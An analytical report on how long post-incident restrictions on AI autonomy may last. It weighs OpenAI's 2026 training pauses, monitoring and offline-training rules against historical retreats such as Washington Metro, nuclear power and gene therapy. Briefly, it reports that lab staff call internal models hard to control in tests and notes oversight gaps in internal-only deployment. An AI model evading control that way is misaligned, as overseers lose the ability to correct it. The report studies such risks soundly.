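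Only the SAFE AI Act aims directly at the growth rate, and most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, or in about July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. Any of the bills would also need the signature of a president who has said he won't slow the industry down. However, Democrats take control of both houses in January, and Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI wants mandatory national rules.

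At the start of December, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards at each step. It has a commercial reason for wanting them. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company said its own pause had hurt its competitive position, and that a developer which holds back alone can fall behind rivals. This displacement gives each company a reason to keep its own pauses short. The proposal leaves open where the first limit would be and how a developer would pass the check.

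A more immediate change could come from staff. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer think their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to control in internal tests. Some employees want to stop training, and others are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

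To the public, keeping a model inside the company would be a lasting retreat, but the developer could still use it to write code and do research. Anthropic pointed out in its response that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Some of the most autonomous work would move to where outsiders can see the least of it.

### Which changes look lasting

| Change | State in early December 2026 | Judgement |
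|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week stop in some reinforcement learning | Over | Pause |
| OpenAI's stop in training and evaluation, 20 September to 1 October | Over | Pause |
| Delay of GPT-6.1 Astra | A later version is public | Pause |
| Frontier training without live internet | In force | Standing restriction |
| Monitoring, central halt and staged review | In force | Standing restriction |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Unclear since August | Too recent to tell |
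| Anthropic's frozen training environments | No end date given | Too recent to tell |
| Lawsuit, federal bills, internal-only models | Pending or under debate | Too recent to tell |

"Standing" means only that a rule has no end date. OpenAI wrote most of these rules itself, has had them for less than four months, and could change them without asking anyone. It justifies training offline by the current state of safety research, so it would presumably drop that rule if it thought the research had improved enough.

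The standing rules could still cause a longer delay than the pauses did. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference computing (the computing used to run models) that it monitored. A company that monitored all its work at that rate could do only 83% as much (1/1.2) with the same computing. If its computing budget doubled every six months, it would reach each later milestone about seven weeks late, while the two pauses together lasted 25 days. If it monitored only half of what it ran, the delay would also be about 25 days.

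The drawbacks of offline training are harder to estimate. Models that practise on a simulated internet may become worse at using the real one, which would hold back the consumer agents that OpenAI is selling, or they may lose very little if the simulation is good. The first models trained entirely under the October rules should give an early indication, if OpenAI publishes how they compare with older models on tasks that need the web.

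## Retreats that lasted years or decades

It is too early to know how long OpenAI's new training rules will last, but a few retreats in other technologies have lasted long enough to follow almost to the end. Washington's subway took its trains off automatic control for 15 years, and American utilities ordered no new nuclear reactors for about three decades. The first US approval of a gene therapy for an inherited disease came 18 years after a patient's death. This section includes these cases and the exit from portfolio insurance because the retreats were long, so they can show how a long retreat happens but not how often an incident leads to one.

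### Washington Metro

Metro opened in 1976 with trains that drove themselves during rush hours while an operator watched from the cab. *Automatic train operation* speeds the train up and stops it at stations. A separate protection system keeps trains apart by detecting where each one is and limiting the speed of those behind. According to the *Rail Operations and Safety Update* from WMATA, which runs Metro, the protection system is the same whether a person or a computer is driving.

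That system divides the track into sections, and a transmitter sends a signal through the rails of each section to a receiver. When a train enters, its wheels connect the two rails and divert the signal away from the receiver, so the system treats the section as occupied.

On 22 June 2009, a track circuit near Fort Totten station failed to detect a stopped train. NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) attributes the failure to a faulty module, which produced a stray signal that reached the receiver without passing through the rails. The occupied section therefore appeared empty, and the system allowed the next train to travel at 55 mph. Its operator appears to have pressed the emergency brake, but too late. She and eight passengers died.

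Within a day, Metro put all its trains under manual control and described this as a temporary precaution. But the fault was in the protection system, which manual trains also relied on, and the train that was hit had been under manual control. The change may have helped a little, since a person driving might have approached more cautiously, but it left the faulty circuits in place. To deal with those, engineers began checking data from all 3,000 circuits twice a day for trains that had vanished from the system, and Metro spent $106 million replacing 1,700 circuits, according to Reason's *After 12 Years of False Starts, D.C. Metro Once Again Plots Return*.

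The same kind of fault had nearly caused two collisions in 2005. Metro's engineers devised a better test for it afterwards, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about the test. Metro did not pull back after the near misses, and its pullback after the fatal crash targeted the wrong part of the system.

The NTSB published the cause in July 2010, and automatic operation returned for good in December 2024. The time needed to replace the circuits explains only the early part of that gap. Metro ran the Red Line automatically for a few months in 2015, which suggests the equipment there was largely ready. After a passenger died in a smoke-filled tunnel and trains derailed, Metro focused on repairing the tracks. It dropped further plans to bring back automatic operation in 2017 and 2018.

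By then the long gap had made it harder to bring automatic running back. Greater Greater Washington's *While still working on train automation, Metro makes moves* reports that many operators who had used the system in service had left, that the signalling departments were short of staff, and that newer rules protecting track workers conflicted with it. In 2021 Metro's regulator, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), found that Metro had not started the safety certification it needed and that some departments didn't know what others were doing.

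Metro could also tolerate manual driving because operators were already in the cabs, so the trains kept running, only more slowly and less smoothly. WMATA's *Rail Automation Program Update*, from September 2023, estimated that automation would save about $10 million a year, which is little for an agency that spends more than $2 billion a year on operations. A manager who restored automatic trains would have gained little and would have been blamed if there had been another crash.

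After 2021, a panel from the American Public Transportation Association, the industry's trade body, reviewed and supported the plan. Metro also began to present automation as a safety measure, because human drivers sometimes pass red signals and open doors on the wrong side. It brought back automatic doors first, as the simpler function, and had them on all lines by July 2024. WUSA9 reported that an earlier attempt on the Red Line had lasted only days because doors closed too soon. On 9 December 2024, after an in-depth review of the programme, the WMSC agreed to automatic trains on the Red Line. They started on 15 December, and the other lines followed by June 2025.

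After the return to automatic operation, trains began overshooting stations more often, and Metro added new safeguards on 31 December, according to WMSC's *ATO Training Inspection* (2025). The Red Line still had 30 overruns in April 2025, but Metro treated them as a reliability problem and kept expanding automatic operation. It could cite WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025), which counted no red signals passed on the automatic Red Line since December and three on the lines still driven manually. Metro also restored the system's original top speed of 75 mph.

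Operators still take over when trains in both directions share one track. WMSC's *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025) describes an August 2025 inspection in which they did so on all five trains. Even before the crash, Metro had never been fully automatic. Operators had been working the doors by hand since April 2008, more than a year earlier, according to a news report carried by BLET, a train drivers' union.

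The crash therefore caused the switch to manual control and perhaps the first five or six years of it. Other emergencies, lost skills and weak incentives explain most of the rest. A software company could also easily lose the staff who know how to run a system safely, and its rules could change in ways that no longer fit the system, though it would not have to replace 1,700 pieces of trackside equipment.

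### Nuclear power

On 28 March 1979, a stuck valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania let cooling water escape, and about half of one reactor's core melted. Little radiation got out, and studies have found no effect on health. For decades afterwards, no American utility completed a newly ordered reactor, so people often blame the accident for ending the industry's growth.

US utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) compiles the dates on which US reactors received construction permits, opened or were cancelled. Utilities placed their last order in 1978, and they later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. The published version, *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013), finds that 40% of all US cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before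 the accident.

The main reason was probably slower growth in demand. US electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis, and by about 3% a year afterwards. Utilities usually aim for 15–20% more capacity than peak demand, but they had 35% more in 1975 and at least 30% more in every year to 1984. Interest rates also rose to about 20% around 1980, which made it very expensive to finance plants that take many years to build and earn nothing until they open. Companies had begun building some plants with as little as a tenth of the design finished, so they had to make expensive changes during construction.

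The accident still played some part. Most cancellations came after it, and stricter rules raised the cost of half-built plants. Koomey and Hultman think these effects were real but smaller than those of the other causes combined. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) disagree, arguing that the accident halted the growth of the US fleet and held back research in nuclear physics. But they start from a goal of 1,000 US plants by 2000, which was a poor guide to the industry's actual path. Electricity demand was growing at less than half its old rate, so utilities would have had little use for that many plants.

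The history of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island fits the economic explanation. It restarted in 1985 and ran until September 2019. Physics Today's *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close* links such closures to cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand. In 2024 its owner announced that it would reopen the reactor to supply Microsoft, whose data centres need a great deal of power.

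Chernobyl was a far worse accident. A reactor exploded there on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive material across Europe. In *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy*, Csereklyei (2014) compared Chernobyl's effect with those of Three Mile Island and a smaller accident at Lucens, Switzerland, in 1969. The study measures how much reactor capacity each of 31 countries began building each year from 1965 to 2009, controlling for how much the country had started the year before and how much energy it used.

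An accident's effect might last for one year or for forty, so Csereklyei tried every combination of lengths for the three accidents. That meant 30,504 versions of the model per country, from which she kept the one that fitted best. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2013), gives the detailed results:

- Three Mile Island had no measurable effect on construction worldwide, but a large one in the United States that lasted to the end of the data.
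- Chernobyl had a large negative effect worldwide. Csereklyei calculates that countries would otherwise have started 82% more capacity a year while the effect lasted. The estimate shrinks by about a third if the model allows for a steady worldwide decline.
- The effect of Chernobyl ended after nine years in China, 13 in India and 19 in South Korea. In Belgium, Canada, Germany and several other countries it had not ended by 2009. Japan showed no negative effect.

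The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Choosing the length of effect that best fits each country and then testing it on the same data exaggerates an accident's importance. The method even produced a lasting effect of the small Swiss accident on China, which Csereklyei herself calls highly questionable. France stopped building partly because reactors already supplied 65–70% of its electricity. Most countries started no reactors in most years, so percentage changes don't mean much.

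Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, counted operating reactors in 34 countries and found that growth slowed sharply after Chernobyl in 1986, by 0.3 to 0.7 reactors per country per year, depending on the method. The slowdown was much larger in democracies, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) quotes the paper's estimate that Chernobyl has led to 389 fewer reactors worldwide. That figure matches the paper's lowest estimate, 0.301 reactors per country per year, multiplied by 34 countries and 38 years.

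That calculation assumes that growth would have continued at its pre-1986 average rate for another 38 years, but construction starts had been falling worldwide since 1977, according to Csereklyei. The estimate is also based on the number of operating reactors, which falls when plants close, so Chernobyl's estimated effect includes plants that shut decades later because of cheap gas or the Fukushima accident.

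Counting operating reactors also makes it hard to date a retreat. The number in the United States kept rising through the early 1980s because utilities had ordered those reactors years earlier. Makarin and colleagues take the rise as a sign that Three Mile Island did little harm, but by the time the count levelled off, after Chernobyl, nobody had placed an order for eight years. Similarly, the number of AI agents in use could keep growing for a while after companies stopped planning new ones, although the lag would be far shorter than for reactors.

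The paper is more convincing on why opposition lasted. After Chernobyl, members of Congress who received money from fossil-fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power, and the companies gave more. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions began making many more speeches against nuclear energy, but no more about health in general. Coal and oil interests had opposed nuclear power since the 1950s, and the accident made their case more persuasive.

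The retreat also kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, because democracies built few new ones but still needed the electricity. After Chernobyl, the average age of reactors in democracies rose by nearly four years relative to reactors elsewhere. Older designs have more accidents, so a retreat that people wanted for safety may have increased some of the risk.

After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, governments acted much faster. Germany shut down about half its nuclear capacity. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) uses hourly data to estimate which power plants would have run without the shutdowns. Makarin and colleagues cite a later version that puts the cost to society at three to eight billion euros a year, because Germany burned more fossil fuel and its air became dirtier. Fukushima wasn't the only cause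 of this retreat either, since Germany had decided in 2000 to leave nuclear power and reversed that decision shortly before the accident.

Japan had 54 reactors before Fukushima, ran none for almost two years from September 2013, and had restarted 14 by the end of 2024. China stopped approving new reactors in 2011, resumed in late 2012, and by 2024 had about four times as many reactors as before the accident. The same accident led to a retreat of more than a decade in Japan, a pause in China and a permanent exit in another country. By April 2026 nuclear power was coming back into favour more widely, as Isachenkov (2026) reported in *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again*.

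Cost continued to limit the industry even where governments wanted reactors. The estimated cost of two reactors in Georgia, the first new American ones in decades, rose from $14 billion to $23 billion during construction. Makarin and colleagues put recent Chinese reactors at about $2 billion each and four to six years to build. AI software doesn't have such long lead times, although the data centres and power plants it depends on do. A software failure also can't contaminate land for decades as Chernobyl did, and that contamination is a large part of why people in Europe still remember the accident.

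### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats disease by putting working genes into a patient's cells, usually with a virus altered to carry them. In September 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested such a virus on Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old whose liver could not process ammonia properly. He was managing the disorder with diet and drugs, and the trial was meant to test safety, not to cure him. His immune system reacted severely to the virus, and he died four days later.

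The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates US medicines, found that the researchers had broken the trial's rules. Gelsinger's ammonia level had been too high for him to take part, and the consent form had not mentioned that monkeys had died after similar treatment. In January 2000 the agency halted all the university's gene therapy trials. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, then asked about similar trials elsewhere. Researchers disclosed 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had reported on time. As with Cruise, the authorities faced missing information as well as the harm itself.

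Gene therapy was in difficulty before its famous accident, much as nuclear orders were before 1979, although researchers were still starting more trials every year. In 1995 a panel reviewing the NIH's spending on the field, then about $200 million a year, concluded that no trial had clearly shown a benefit to patients.

The number of new gene therapy trials did stop growing after 1999. In the *Journal of Gene Medicine*'s worldwide database, it rose from fewer than 40 in 1994 to about 115 in 1999, then stayed between roughly 80 and 120 a year for the next 12 years. The total since 1989 passed 1,800 in 2012 and reached almost 2,600 in 2017, so the annual average rose to about 160 in those five years.

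The number of gene therapy trials had been doubling about every three years before Jesse Gelsinger died, and then it stopped growing for more than a decade. It is hard to attribute all of the lost growth to his death, because biotechnology shares collapsed from March 2000 and investors withdrew from many unproven treatments. The earlier growth also came from a very small base and couldn't have continued for long, because most inherited diseases have few patients.

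The next setback was technical. In April 2000, seven months after Gelsinger's death, a team in Paris reported the field's first clear success, having given working immune systems to infants born without them. Four of the ten children in the trial eventually developed leukaemia, some of them two to three years after treatment, and one died. The virus used to deliver the gene had inserted it next to one that can cause cancer. In January 2003 the FDA halted about 30 American trials that used the same kind of virus on blood stem cells. It began to allow some of them again within months, but researchers still needed a safer virus, which took years to develop.

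The first gene therapies the FDA approved used different methods from the one that killed Gelsinger. In August 2017 it approved Kymriah, which alters a patient's immune cells outside the body so that they attack leukaemia. In December it approved Luxturna, which delivers a working gene to the retina of people with an inherited form of blindness. Some people count a modified virus against melanoma, approved in 2015, as the first gene therapy. Luxturna's first human trial began in 2007, so even a successful treatment took ten years to reach approval.

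James Wilson, who led the Pennsylvania institute, could not run human trials in the United States until 2010. Meanwhile, his laboratory searched for viruses that provoke a weaker immune reaction. One that it found is used in Zolgensma, which the FDA approved in 2019 to treat a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Development also continued abroad. In 2003 China approved a gene therapy for cancer that used the same family of viruses as the Pennsylvania trial, and Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012.

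Gelsinger's death led to the halt in Pennsylvania, stricter reporting and a retreat from high doses of that virus. It probably also frightened away some investors and young researchers, though nobody has measured how many. His death can't account for most of the 18 years, because in 1999 no treatment was ready for approval and the most promising one turned out to cause cancer.

Some of this delay has no equivalent in software, where a company can withdraw a faulty version and test its replacement thousands of times in a day. Doctors cannot remove a virus from a patient's cells once it has inserted a gene, and the leukaemia took years to appear, so every improvement needed a new trial and a long wait.

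## Why some restrictions end and others stay

Washington's Metro called its switch to manual driving temporary, but it lasted 15 years, while OpenAI's second training pause lasted 11 days. The seriousness of the failure explains part of the difference but not all of it. Cruise permanently lost its driverless permits after a crash that the victim survived. Users' trust, organisations' memory, political attention, lawsuits and competition can each lengthen or shorten a restriction. Most of the research on these factors was done in laboratories or on drug companies and medical devices, so it is a better guide to how each factor works than to how long a particular restriction on AI will last.

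### Trust after a visible mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies with about 2,400 people. In the first, participants played a business school admissions officer and forecast how well real students had done, using facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts and how far off each one was. Others made 15 forecasts themselves and saw their own errors, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would decide a bonus of up to $10.

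The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90–97% larger when they ranked US states by airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% had watched the model beat the human, and even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. In one of the four studies that allowed this comparison, the gap could have been due to chance. Seeing the model's errors reduced confidence in it in every study, while seeing a person's larger errors reduced confidence in the person in only one.

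An AI system could therefore lose users after a failure even if it was safer than the people it replaced. But participants chose within minutes of seeing the errors and had little money at stake, so the studies can't show how long the aversion lasts.

People were much more willing to use an imperfect model when they could adjust its forecasts slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) asked people to predict students' maths scores and told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a later study, the size of the permitted change hardly mattered. The model was chosen by 71% of people who could adjust it by 10 or by 5 percentiles, 68% of those who could adjust it by only 2, and 47% of those who couldn't adjust it at all.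 People who could adjust the forecasts also kept more of their confidence in the model after learning that it had made mistakes.

So an approval rule after an incident might help people return to a system sooner without making it much safer. In one of the studies, people who could change half of the model's forecasts by any amount chose it far more often, but their results were no better than those of people who had to use it unchanged or not at all. Kahl (2021), in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, describes a proposal by Shariff and colleagues for "fear placebos", visible and cheap concessions that calm the public without hindering manufacturers. Such a concession would look like a pullback but leave autonomy almost unchanged.

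Kahl also reports experiments by Awad and colleagues on crashes in which a human driver and a machine both made mistakes. Participants blamed the human more, and the researchers thought the public might under-react to such crashes. That fits Tesla's history, where the driver is legally responsible for what the car does, whereas a driverless taxi has no driver to blame.

### How trust comes back

In Lee (1992), *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant either by hand or with automatic controllers that sometimes failed. Their trust in the controllers changed gradually over several trials. Together with their confidence in their own skill and their individual biases, trust accounted for 61–87% of the variation in how much they used the controllers. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of this and related work by Lee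 and Neville Moray, reports that trust fell and then recovered after a temporary fault, but kept falling after a persistent one until operators understood the problem and learned to work around it.

The effect of a single fault fades roughly exponentially, which changes the arithmetic of a level loss. If an incident drives away a fraction x of use and the shortfall then shrinks at a rate k, the delay after a time t is

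delay = −ln(1 − x·e^(−kt))/g

As an invented example, suppose 30% of users leave after an incident, the shortfall halves every three months, and use would otherwise double every year. Right after the incident, use is about six months behind where it would have been. A year later, it is about ten days behind. A loss of trust that recovers this way causes almost no lasting delay, so a long retreat requires something that stops the recovery.

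Lee and See describe one way a restriction can last. In Lee and Moray's work, trust didn't recover fully even when the automation became reliable again, perhaps because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer watch it work. People who stop using a system get no new evidence about it, so they have no reason to resume. A ban is therefore riskier for a system's future than an approval rule, because an AI agent that proposes actions for a person to approve is still building a record. During its first halt, Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it could keep collecting evidence.

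More recent experiments suggest that aversion to algorithms is neither universal nor fixed. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgment. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested 1,199 people, who judged an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than identical human ones when told that humans usually made such decisions. In *As the status quo shifts we're becoming more forgiving* (The Week, 2025), Tariq describes people as more tolerant once algorithms are the norm. If so, each year of ordinary use makes the next incident less damaging to trust.

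The kind of mistake matters too. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments in which participants relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make an error that even people with little expertise recognise. As the title indicates, they also avoided people who made such errors, so some of what looks like distrust of machines may be ordinary distrust of anyone who fails badly. A coding agent's subtle bug may cause less distrust than a taxi driving through a row of cones, because people may not notice the bug.

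Efforts to reduce aversion to algorithms have had small effects. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm had a larger effect, 0.55. One promising method is to tell people how many others found the algorithm useful, which companies with popular products do anyway.

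### What organisations forget

Managers decide on many restrictions, and their caution also fades. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) develops a theory from NASA's Challenger and Columbia space shuttle accidents. In this theory, a serious error shifts an organisation's focus towards safety and away from other aims, such as efficiency or innovation. The effect then weakens, the other aims return, and the conditions for the next error build up.

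The researchers tested the theory on 146 companies that introduced new drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), 48 of them had a serious error, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons or having to add a prominent warning to its label. These companies then applied for significantly fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles linked to new clinical trials. Their caution declined over time, which the researchers attribute to staff turnover, reorganisation, new leaders, pressure from investors, and complacency after a long period without trouble.

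A company that withdraws a drug also loses income, which could reduce its patenting for a while, and the FDA may demand extra tests that eventually end. The same rise and fall could therefore occur without anyone forgetting. But forgetting would fit what happened at Tesla, which tightened its checks on drivers in December 2023 and within two years was letting FSD users look away more than before.

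Restrictions can also last longer because organisations lose the skills they stop practising, including those needed to lift the restriction. During its years of manual driving, Metro lost many of the operators who knew how to run trains automatically. A company that pauses an AI system for a few weeks is at little risk of this, but one that dissolves the team may find the restriction hard to reverse even after the original fault is gone.

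### Rules that outlast attention

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described the *issue-attention cycle*, in which public attention to a problem rises and falls. As Matthew Cahn summarises it, experts recognise a problem before the public does. A crisis then alarms people and makes them enthusiastic about a solution. Their support weakens as they realise what it would cost, and interest declines. Finally the issue enters "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

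*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the idea against changes in the organisation of the US federal government. Activity peaked during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern. Governments therefore tend to build agencies and rules while people are paying attention, and these remain after attention fades. Whoever repeals one risks blame for the next accident, usually for a benefit that few voters notice. The NYSE kept its curbs on program trading for 17 years, long after the anger of 1989 had passed.

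US trading rules also show that timing matters. Regulators adopted the market access rule and trading pauses for individual stocks within months of the 2010 flash crash, and these rules or their successors are still in force. The CFTC proposed Regulation AT five years after the crash and never adopted it. The dispute over source code would have made it hard to adopt at any time, but by then the crash was a much weaker argument for it.

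A rule can last without causing a lasting retreat from autonomy. Circuit breakers have existed since 1988, and computers have taken over most trading in that time. To keep autonomy down, a rule has to apply to ordinary operation, as China's limits on index futures did, and not only to emergencies.

In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) examined which earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents change policy. He treated them as *focusing events*, sudden disasters that draw public and official attention to a problem. The Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989 caused highly visible damage, and the outrage ended 14 years of deadlock in Congress over a law on cleaning up spills. Birkland found that Three Mile Island had less concrete results because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised.

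Visible harm and a ready proposal thus seem to help restrictions last. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did little damage that ordinary people could see, but members of Congress now have bills they could return to after a worse incident. Birkland also found that an event's effects vary greatly with its type and with the groups already active in the field, so one oil spill is a poor basis for predicting the politics of AI.

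### Lawsuits and withdrawn suppliers

Liability can restrict a technology without any regulator acting. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies medical implants, many of which contain plastics from large chemical companies. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after widespread problems with its product. Patients couldn't recover much from it, so they sued DuPont, which had supplied the material. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits.

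Suppliers then began withdrawing from the whole implant market, including heart valves and other devices that were not involved in the lawsuits. Implants were a tiny part of their business, so the sales they gave up were small compared with the risk. Patenting of implants other than jaw and breast implants fell by 36% relative to other medical devices. The decline started in 1990 and grew as more suppliers left. A general loss of interest in implants is an unlikely explanation, because American firms' implant patents fell even relative to those of foreign firms, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily.

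In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant. Patenting recovered gradually four to five years later, more than a decade after Vitek's bankruptcy. It didn't rise above its earlier trend, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than postponed. Galasso and Luo treat the recovery as illustrative, since other factors may have contributed.

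They name AI and robotics as fields where the same thing could happen, because harm is hard to predict and many firms are small enough to go bankrupt. Start-ups that sell AI agents often depend on a much larger company's model. The comparison is weaker for developers such as OpenAI, whose main business is AI and who couldn't abandon it as easily as DuPont abandoned implants. It fits better for a general cloud provider or an insurer, for which agents are a small and worrying line of business.

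Almost the opposite happened after October 2009, when a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that wrong scanner settings had exposed more than 200 patients to up to eight times the normal radiation dose during CT brain scans. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), the same two economists compared patents for controlling or reducing radiation with other patents for the same kinds of machine. They found that the safety patents more than doubled relative to the others after the scandal. The number of new products also rose, although the FDA took longer to approve them.

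After 2010, doctors ordered far fewer high-radiation CT scans, but invention increased and hospitals became more likely to replace or upgrade their scanners. Some improvements were simple alerts that warned staff of a high dose. Others revived a long-unused method of constructing images, which was slower but needed much less radiation. In Galasso and Luo's model, an increase in perceived risk raises total innovation if existing products are much less safe than science allows, and may lower it if they are already close to that limit. Gene therapy researchers had no safer virus ready in 1999, while Replit could separate its test and live databases as soon as it decided to.

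Lawsuits against device makers produced a mixture of the two patterns. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo found that companies sued by patients, and others in the same category, introduced fewer new products, but patenting didn't slow. They also found that the decline didn't spread to other categories and that litigation seemed to lead firms to develop safer devices. All this research concerns devices and patents, and patents don't measure how much a machine may do without supervision, but it suggests that an incident can redirect an industry's effort without reducing it.

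### Stopping alone and stopping together

A company that stops alone can fall behind by far more than the length of the stop. Suppose two equal firms share a market that doubles every year. One stops for three months, all its customers move to the other, and only half return. The firm that stopped is now 15 months behind its old path, three from the stop and 12 from losing half its customers. The industry has lost no time, because the rival served everyone.

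If a rule stops both firms for the same three months and customers wait, each firm falls three months behind but neither loses market share. The shared stop hurts a firm much less than stopping alone would have, but it delays the technology, which the lone stop did not. OpenAI has said that its own pause hurt its competitive position, so it could want common limits. Because those limits would delay the technology, they would also matter more to a forecast than OpenAI's own pauses did.

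Rivals don't always gain from another firm's failure. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* cites two studies with opposite results. Ball and colleagues found that medical device recalls hurt innovation at the recalled firm and helped its rivals. Krieger and colleagues found that after drug withdrawals, the affected firm added research projects, mostly by buying them, while rivals cut back. Customers may see a failure as one company's mistake or as a warning about all similar products. In the CT scandal, firms whose machines weren't involved also developed safety features, and the industry association wrote common standards for alerts.

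A shared rule removes the competitive pressure only if it covers everything customers could switch to. US circuit breakers come close, since they halt all trading in US shares at the same moment. The legal threat to American suppliers of implant materials fell short because foreign implant makers could still find materials. A US limit on frontier AI would leave Chinese developers free to continue, which is one reason Amodei wanted an agreement with China.

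A rule that stops everyone can also be harder to end, because no competitor is still running the system and showing that it works, and no company is losing customers fast enough to campaign hard for its return. China's limits on index futures applied to everyone and held trading down for years. When California suspended Cruise, by contrast, Waymo kept giving regulators and passengers new evidence about driverless taxis every day.

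### The cases compared

The table compares the main cases on five questions. "Repairable" means the operator could fix the immediate cause within about a year.

| Case | Repairable? | Who could stop it? | Conditions for return stated? | Substitute | Did rivals carry on? | Length of retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems, late 1980s | No | Each company | No | Specialists, simpler software | Some | About 20 years |
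| Portfolio insurance, 1987 | No | Pension funds | No | Put options, collars | Yes, banks | Lasting |
| US trading programs, 2010 | Yes | Exchanges, regulators, firms | Yes, preset | Too few human traders | Yes | Too short to see |
| Index futures in China, 2015 | No | The authorities | No | Unclear | No | Years |
| Tesla Autopilot, 2023 | Partly | Tesla and NHTSA | Never stopped | FSD | Yes | No visible dip |
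| Uber's test cars, 2018 | Yes | Arizona and Uber | No | Human drivers | Yes | Nine months, then sold |
| Cruise, 2023 | Software yes, credibility no | California DMV, Cruise | Satisfy the DMV | Human drivers, Waymo | Yes | Permanent |
| Waymo on freeways, May 2026 | Apparently | Waymo | No | City streets | No equal rival | Ten weeks |
| Waymo on freeways, November 2026 | Unproven | California DMV | Yes | City streets | No equal rival | Not over |
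| ChatGPT at Samsung, 2023 | Yes | Samsung | Yes | Its own model | Yes | About six months to a substitute |
| Replit's agent, 2025 | Yes | Replit | No | Planning mode | Yes | About two months |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | Partly | OpenAI | Only vaguely | Released models | Yes | 11 days |
| Washington Metro, 2009 | Yes | Metro, later also its regulator | No | Manual driving | No rivals | 15 years |
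| US reactor orders, 1979 | Valve yes, costs no | Utilities, regulator | No | Coal and gas | Abroad | About 30 years, begun earlier |
| Gene therapy, 1999 | No | FDA | Case by case | Older treatments | Abroad | 18 years to first approval |

Leaving out Waymo's unfinished case, eight of the 14 retreats were long and six were short. Whether the fault could be repaired separates the two groups fairly well. Every short retreat had at least a partial or apparent fix, though Waymo's turned out not to work. But Uber, Cruise and Metro had repairable faults and still retreated for a long time, and the nuclear case is arguably another exception. A quick repair seems nearly necessary for a quick return, but it clearly isn't enough.

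The other questions are worse at predicting whether a restriction ends. Public authorities delayed Cruise and gene therapy, but companies and their customers abandoned expert systems and portfolio insurance without any order. Operators stated conditions for return in some short cases and not in others. Nearly every case had a substitute, so it mattered more whether people could accept the substitute indefinitely, as Metro could with manual driving. Whether rivals carried on is a good predictor of what happened to the technology but a poor predictor of what happened to the firm.

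A sixth question, whether whoever controlled the return had much to gain from it, fits all 14 cases. OpenAI, Replit and Waymo did. Metro expected to save only about $10 million a year, Uber was losing money on its cars, and California's DMV earns nothing from taxi rides. The fit is weaker evidence than it appears, because anyone choosing a question after seeing the outcomes can find one that fits, and a company that never came back can easily seem to have had little to gain for that reason alone.

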